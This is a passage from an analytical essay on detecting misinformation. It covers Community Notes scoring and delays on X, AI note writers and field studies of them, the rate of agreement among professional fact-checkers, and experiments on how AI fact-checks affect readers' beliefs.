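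The penalty makes it harder for notes with few ratings to qualify. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that pull the note's score toward zero, so a note with k ratings keeps only k/(k + 9) of its iₙ. Note A's score falls from 0.7 to 0.48, which is still enough to qualify. With ten ratings in the same proportions, its score would be 0.37, and it would need more ratings to qualify.

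Even a mildly favorable rating can hurt a note. In this example, "somewhat helpful" is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Because this is below the 0.40 threshold, it could disqualify a note that had barely qualified.

### Who does the understanding

The formula doesn't use the words of the post or the note. Raters work out what a post implies and whether the implication is false, so the program can help identify misleading posts without doing either. If a post had used WorldNetDaily's story about Scouts and condoms, a rater could see which false conclusion readers might draw and approve a note saying that the policy dated from the early 1990s. Raters are also readers, so their reactions are some evidence of what other readers will find misleading.

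Community Notes is therefore a good example of software that detects misinformation usefully without a theory of mind. But the software relies on people who have one, so it is not a counterexample to premise 4. Those people also provide much of the knowledge that premise 3 requires, usually by following the note's link.

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which often but not always matches whether it is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the notes in a study about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that subject has plenty of authoritative sources. The Oversight Board warns that when most contributors belong to one dominant group, they may agree on a note that misleads people about a minority.

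Volunteers also depend on professional fact-checkers. Fact-checking organizations are among the most cited sources in published notes on X, so the Board expects that cutting their funding would leave volunteers with less evidence to cite.

### Delay and notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Laprevotte reports that 9 percent do on X and, citing Meta, 6 percent on Meta's platforms. On X, those notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, though another analysis, cited by the Oversight Board, found an average of 65.7 hours.

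Most people who will see a post have already seen it by the time a note appears. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has occurred. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. But if 80 percent of the reposts had already happened, the note would prevent only about 9 percent of the total.

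Many of the notes that go unpublished are good. According to a study cited by the Oversight Board, users never saw a note on 74 percent of the misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate one. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the 0.40 threshold. A third were rated well enough to qualify but had too few ratings. Waiting seldom helped, since more than two-thirds of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established contributors after the third day.

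Other notes stay unpublished because only one political side supports them. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, describes a separate check that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized, even if most of those ratings are favorable. Mündges argues that this system lets partisans block accurate corrections. R Street's figures are consistent with that concern. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 8.9 percent of all human notes on X appeared publicly, compared with 5.7 percent of those on politics. Some of the political notes may have been worse, but a system that requires agreement across viewpoints will tend to miss falsehoods that one side wants to believe.

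Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. The measures count support and opposition on each side separately, so one side cannot get a note published alone. In a replay of the ratings on 857,256 notes, this rule published 75 percent of the notes that X had published. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not, which raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had published. For notes that both rules published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which is small compared with the average delay of 26 hours. Most of the benefit would therefore come from the additional notes.

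Publishing notes after fewer ratings could make the system easier to manipulate, so Laprevotte's rule requires that a note would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. But an organized group could supply many more. In simulations Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer on September 2, 2025. Developers can connect a program that proposes notes, but only people can rate them. In an early count reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent, according to the news site Indicator.

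X's own system, the Community Writer, is now the largest. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes that appeared. It works in stages:

1. It collects posts that users have questioned. Some have used a button to request a note, while others have asked X's chatbot, "@grok is this true?"
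2. A small model predicts whether a post is likely to end up with a public note. It uses the text, the author's history, and the number of views and replies.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and either draft notes or decide that the post doesn't need one.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters probably won't find helpful, including drafts that resemble recent failures.
5. After the note is submitted, another model watches the ratings and deletes the note if it is likely to fail, so that volunteers don't waste time on it.

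Very few posts make it through all these stages. For the largest of the four feeds of questioned posts, the numbers over 28 days were:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the small model | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Public note | 946 |

Having a small, cheap model choose posts for the expensive ones saves money and raters' time, but it loses some worthwhile cases. The feed included 73.4 percent of the posts on which a human-written note had succeeded, and the small model's selection reduced that share to 55.8 percent.

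These models learn to predict what raters will approve of, which takes some ability to anticipate human judgments. Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *COMMUNITYNOTES*, found that even fairly small language models can do this. Their best model for English reached an F1 of 0.92 at predicting whether raters had found a note helpful. The models were much worse at predicting the raters' reasons, with F1 scores below 0.70. The researchers left out the majority of notes, which never got enough ratings for a verdict, so the task was probably easier than judging every proposed note.

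Training AI writers to predict approval does little to encourage accurate corrections that one political side will reject. They may therefore reproduce the gaps in coverage that the bridging rule creates.

AI writers have still extended coverage overall. Miller and colleagues report that X publishes 86 percent more notes a day than it did before the first AI writer arrived. Among posts with a public note in June, 42 percent had no note proposed by a person and 30 percent had none proposed by an AI. People contributed most on fast-moving subjects and on those that required more awareness of context.

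In February 2026, X also introduced a system for people and AI to write notes together, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it when contributors suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to accept factual corrections and added context, and the notes improved most when someone had challenged a draft's main claim. But the jointly written notes appeared less often than notes by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. Most were written for posts that had neither of the other kinds of note.

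### Li and Bakker's field study

Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. Their study covers 1,614 AI notes on 1,597 posts and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, who could see which notes came from an AI.

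X offered the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it as potentially misleading. Those users had already done much of the detection, so the AI received a far higher proportion of misleading posts than there is on X as a whole. The AI then declined 29.0 percent of the posts it was offered because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9 percent for lack of evidence.

Politically centrist raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale. The difference was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Raters were more likely to say the AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative or biased.

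Yet only 13.07 percent of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes, partly because the AI started later. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while the AI had to wait for users to flag it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI's. Later notes had less time to collect ratings, and the median AI note received 22, compared with 51 for the median human note. Since the scoring formula penalizes notes with few ratings, a good note that arrives late can score lower than a weaker, earlier one.

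To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18. They also qualified for publication slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8 percent of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2 percent of the time. This is good evidence that an AI can write corrections about as well as X's volunteers, and perhaps somewhat better, once somebody has pointed out the post.

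The choice of posts can account for much of the AI's lead in R Street's data, where 18.0 percent of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. That lead seems to contradict the study, but R Street compared all notes on all posts. People may write notes on obscure posts that few raters will ever see, while AI writers receive posts that users have already questioned. On Li and Bakker's set of flagged posts, human notes also appeared at about twice R Street's average rate for human notes.

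The AI's most common weakness was judging whether a post needed correcting. Among raters who had some criticism of a note, 36.6 percent said an AI note was unnecessary, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. Often the reason was that the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. Li and Bakker had tried to prevent these mistakes by giving the AI information about the post's author and the audience's reactions. The AI could find a factual error but sometimes failed to infer that readers already knew the post wasn't serious, which is the kind of inference premise 2 describes.

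It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that it had no tools for finding earlier copies of an image or detecting watermarks.

X has since removed some of the delay by adding larger feeds that include posts with less evidence of users' concern. In June 2026 the median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed, compared with ten hours for the smallest. The Community Writer wrote the first surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where another writer also proposed one.

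### Wrong labels and unchecked answers

Professional labels and user notes both fail during wars, though in different ways. In July 2026, Meta flagged correct information about an attack on Kyiv as false, according to SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026). Such a mistake can keep people from believing accurate news when they urgently need it. If a platform uses matching software, the software can also copy a wrong label to other posts as quickly as a right one.

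User notes would avoid that kind of copying, but they usually take hours to appear. The Oversight Board advises Meta not to introduce them in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, because of the delay and because armed groups or governments might manipulate the ratings. It adds that people who have lost their internet connection or fled their homes cannot take part, so the remaining raters may represent only one side.

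Anyone on X can get an answer much sooner by asking Grok about a post, because its replies don't have to wait for a vote. Grok has made serious mistakes in this role, such as the false story about a transgender pilot and a helicopter crash. The same family of models also writes more than half of the notes that appear on X, but those notes must first pass the models that can reject them and the raters.

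The two uses can also overlap when a contributor cites a chatbot's answer as evidence in a note. Li and Bakker found that 2.6 percent of the human notes in their study linked to Grok, compared with 0.4 percent of their AI writer's notes. Raters still have to check the source of the chatbot's answer.

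## Whether general AI would be enough

If the four premises are true, detecting misinformation in general requires general AI, but general AI may not be enough. It would nearly be enough to meet the human-level standard, since a system that reasons as well as a careful fact-checker should do about as well as one if it has the same documents and time and can call people. But careful fact-checkers sometimes lack evidence, disagree with one another, have no authority to settle a public dispute, and fail to change readers' minds. More intelligence would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

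### Claims without available evidence

Suppose an explosion at a power station blacks out half a city at noon, and a minute later somebody posts, "That was a bomb." A perfect reasoner would start with how often such explosions turn out to be bombs, and revise the figure with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | bomb) / P(evidence | accident)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the evidence fits a bomb and an accident equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If one such explosion in 20 is a bomb, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the day might go like this (all the numbers are invented):

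| Time | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 p.m. | None | 1 | 5% |
| 1 p.m. | A video in which two bangs are audible | 2 | 10% |
| 3 p.m. | The power company finds no fault in its records | 3 | 24% |
| 8 p.m. | Police find traces of explosives | 1,000 | 99.7% |

The post was true, but a program that had to choose between "true" and "false" would have reasoned correctly and still labeled it false until the evening. A more intelligent program could estimate the ratios better, but it could not get from 24 percent to 99.7 percent before the police had searched the site. If another post named the bomber, it might take years to find out whether that post was true.

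Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, describe a case in which evidence arrived late. On April 9, 2021, Snopes looked into a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and rated it "Unproven." Three days later PolitiFact rated the same claim "False."

Sometimes only insiders have the evidence. If two ministers give conflicting accounts of a private phone call and nobody recorded it, a detector can only weigh their track records and motives. Greater intelligence helps more with some state secrets. A troop movement, for example, may leave traces in satellite images or railway schedules that a better reasoner could piece together, although a government can also plant false traces.

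Some mistakes on breaking news come from the model and not just from a lack of evidence. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. A system that lacks evidence can say so every time, so the conflicting answers were at least partly due to flaws in Grok that a better model could avoid. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story, though it suggests that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale.

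Reporters have the same problem in the first hours of a story. They deal with it by saying who told them what and by updating their reports. A detector could do something similar by giving a probability, linking to the evidence behind it and listing what would settle the question.

### The dispute over fact-checking

Judges can also disagree when they have plenty of evidence. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, accused fact-checkers of treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and of rating claims about events that had not happened yet. "Crime has doubled because the mayor cut the police budget," for example, makes a claim about crime, another about the budget and a third about cause and effect. Readers can't tell from a single "Half True" rating which part is wrong. Uscinski and Butler thought such practices relied on an unstated assumption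 that facts are unambiguous and so not open to genuine political debate.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had sampled organizations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selection effects they criticized in fact-checkers. She also objected that they overgeneralized and gave no numbers for some of their criticisms. In her own study, fact-checkers were highly consistent.

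Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement among fact-checkers does not show that they are accurate, since they might agree only because they share political biases. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove they are accurate. Studies of agreement can still show that fact-checkers are unreliable, because two contradictory verdicts on the same claim cannot both be right.

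### How often fact-checkers agree

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had been through both. According to The Washington Stand, the two gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of 77 matching claims, or 64 percent, and Cohen's kappa was 0.47. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

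κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Lim's figures imply that chance would have produced agreement on about 31 percent of the claims, so the two outlets achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. They mostly agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, and disagreed more about ambiguous statements.

An early version of Lim's study made headlines by reporting that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017) found no such cases in the data. Lim had split each scale into two halves, so neighboring ratings on either side of the dividing line counted as opposites. In four cases, for instance, PolitiFact rated a statement "Mostly False" and the Post gave it "Two Pinocchios," its second-mildest rating for a misleading claim. Amazeen, by contrast, treated every degree of inaccuracy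 as the same, which partly explains why she found much more agreement than Lim did.

Lee and colleagues compared Snopes with PolitiFact on claims about any subject from 2016 to August 2022. A program found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact seemed to have checked too. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

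| Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | PolitiFact has no "Miscaptioned" or "Scam" |
| Different focus | 59 | Both rejected a story that Congress had raised its own pay by 21 percent, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen |
| Different claims | 57 | One said that five people died in the January 6 riot, the other that only one did |
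| Different timing | 13 | The DMX claim |
| Contradiction | 1 | A claim about Ben Carson |

The claim about Carson was that he had said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. He had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True." PolitiFact thought the word could mean any American and rated the claim "Mostly False." The only real contradiction was therefore about what Carson meant.

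Lim's study and Lee and colleagues' study found similar raw rates of agreement between fact-checkers, 64 and 70 percent, though Lim's is known for showing that they disagree and Lee and colleagues' for showing that they agree. The main difference is that Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation other than real disagreement for each mismatch, and usually found one. They also compared Snopes with PolitiFact, whose scales are more similar than those of PolitiFact and the Post, which Lim compared. The claims in Lim's study came from politicians, whose statements are often ambiguous.

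A third comparison supports the same conclusion. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the Washington Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of statements Donald Trump made as president. Their scores for how deceptive a statement was correlated at only 0.45, but they almost never disagreed on whether it was false. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Post's database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading.

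Fact-checkers may agree less when they can't choose what to check. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professionals research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. All three agreed on 49.3 percent of them, according to The Washington Stand. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because three people agree unanimously less often than two. But a general misinformation detector would have to judge material more like the articles Facebook flagged than the claims PolitiFact chooses.

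### Detectors trained on disputed labels

A mismatch with a good explanation may be harmless to a reader, but a program that learns from the ratings still gets two different answers to the same question, "False" and "Mostly False."

Naila Dharani, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan compare this with baseball in an article for Chicago Booth. If engineers train a program on videos of pitches and the umpires' calls, it learns to predict what an umpire will call, which is sometimes wrong. A program trained on fact-checkers' labels likewise learns to predict how fact-checkers will label a claim.

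The labels also limit the score a perfect detector could get. Suppose each fact-checker chooses correctly between two labels 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of posts. A detector that is always right will match any one of them on 80 percent, so its developers will think it gets a fifth of posts wrong. If the fact-checkers share a mistaken belief, a detector that copies the mistake will outscore one that doesn't.

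Current models already agree with fact-checkers almost as often as fact-checkers agree with one another. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied requests for fact-checks on X in *@Grok Is This True?*. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports their later results, which include 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. In an earlier sample of 100 posts, the rates were 54.5 percent for the Grok bot on X and 64.0 percent for the fact-checkers. Similar agreement rates don't prove that Grok-3 is as good as a professional, because its mistakes might be more serious. But if fact-checkers agree with one another only about 60 percent of the time, their labels can't show very precisely how good a model is.

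Averaging ratings helps. Allen and colleagues found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. Developers could also keep every judge's label instead of reducing them to a single answer, and score a detector on whether it predicts how the judges disagree. The detector can split a compound claim into parts, which addresses one of Uscinski and Butler's complaints, and tell readers when fact-checkers differ and over what.

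### Who has the authority to decide

A platform that acts on a detector's verdicts gives it power over public debate, and a good test score doesn't settle whether it should have that power. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, begins with what it calls techno-legal approaches, in which governments make rules against misinformation and AI enforces them. The paper argues that this leads to a circle:

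1. To know that the flagged posts really are misinformation, engineers must know that the process that flagged them is reliable.
2. To know that the process is reliable, they must know that the flagged posts really are misinformation.

Checking the AI against expert consensus may not escape the circle. According to the paper, consensus is hard to identify and can change, and experts may go along with it for practical reasons while privately disagreeing. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he thinks will last, such as that the Sun is a star. An AI could get all 30 right and still be unreliable on the questions that people argue about in politics.

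The traditional alternative is free speech, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended in 1859. He argued that open debate lets an unpopular minority persuade the majority if the minority is right, and teaches the majority better reasons for its beliefs if the minority is wrong. The paper points out that a persuasive minority can also convince the majority that safe vaccines are dangerous, and that a mistaken majority can use the debate to find better excuses for its mistake.

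The paper proposes relying on intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and civic groups, who explain expert findings to particular audiences and publicly challenge one another. AI would be one more intermediary that anyone could challenge. However, dishonest intermediaries can win trust by the same methods as honest ones, which the paper calls a "symmetry problem." It argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell the two apart, and that pretending otherwise would be worse.

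The problem is less circular than the paper suggests. Engineers can test a detector on claims that were uncertain when it classified them but that a vote count or court record later settled. High accuracy on those claims is evidence that the detector is reliable, though it is weaker evidence for disputes that are never settled so clearly.

The case for human intermediaries also relies partly on the weaknesses of older software. According to the paper, AI mostly tracks generic features of misinformation and is insensitive to the concerns of particular groups. That fairly describes word-based classifiers, but a general AI could presumably explain a vaccine study to a worried parent as patiently as a good journalist. Even so, that wouldn't mean the parent had agreed to let it decide what other people may read.

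This objection applies mainly to removing posts. A correction with sources leaves the post up for people to argue about, and Community Notes spreads the authority more widely by letting raters with different viewpoints decide which corrections appear.

*Fact-check?* reports that people who ask Grok for fact-checks on X lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. If this split continues, the people who most need a more accurate system's corrections may not accept it as neutral.

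### Whether AI verdicts change beliefs

A correct verdict does little good if readers ignore it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

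ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true ones, confirming three, calling four false and being unsure about 13.

The researchers measured discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's checks changed it by −4.5 points, which could easily be chance. The human-written checks raised it by 18 points. Two kinds of answer from ChatGPT did clear harm:

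- When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points.
- When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in that headline rose by about 9 points.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even those it had correctly labeled false. They may have chosen to check headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the checks misled them.

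The comparison with human fact-checks is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that ChatGPT was right about only 52 percent of the headlines if "unsure" counts as wrong. The human-written checks stated the correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the data on the human-written checks about a year after the rest, so the two sets of participants may have differed. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna said the version of ChatGPT used in the study was "now outdated."

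One result suggests that accuracy isn't enough. Even the human-written checks hardly changed belief in the false headlines. Nearly all of their benefit came from persuading people that true headlines were true.

Newer experiments are more encouraging. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs meaningfully more accurate. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people who received replies tailored to them moved further toward the truth than a control group and were more likely to say they had changed their minds. Tailoring a reply takes some understanding of what the reader believes, so better theory of mind might help a system correct misinformation as well as detect it.

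The harm from "unsure" answers complicates the advice that a detector should abstain when it lacks evidence. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began by calling the claim possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support. "No reliable source has reported this" might have a different effect from "It is possible," even though both leave the question open. DeVerna and colleagues cite other research showing that people can take an uncertain fact-check to mean that a claim is false, so designers need to test the wording.

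Corrections also have to reach people, because a reply that few people open can do little about a post that millions have seen. Grok usually answers within seconds, but *Fact-check?* cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges that found Grok's answers often reached only small audiences.

Relying on AI may weaken people's own ability to detect misinformation over time. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of headlines and images. They were 21 percent more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help. But they became worse at doing it without the chatbot, according to a summary of Conner-Simons's reporting. The study was small, but if the effect is general, an accurate detector could leave people more vulnerable to whatever it misses.
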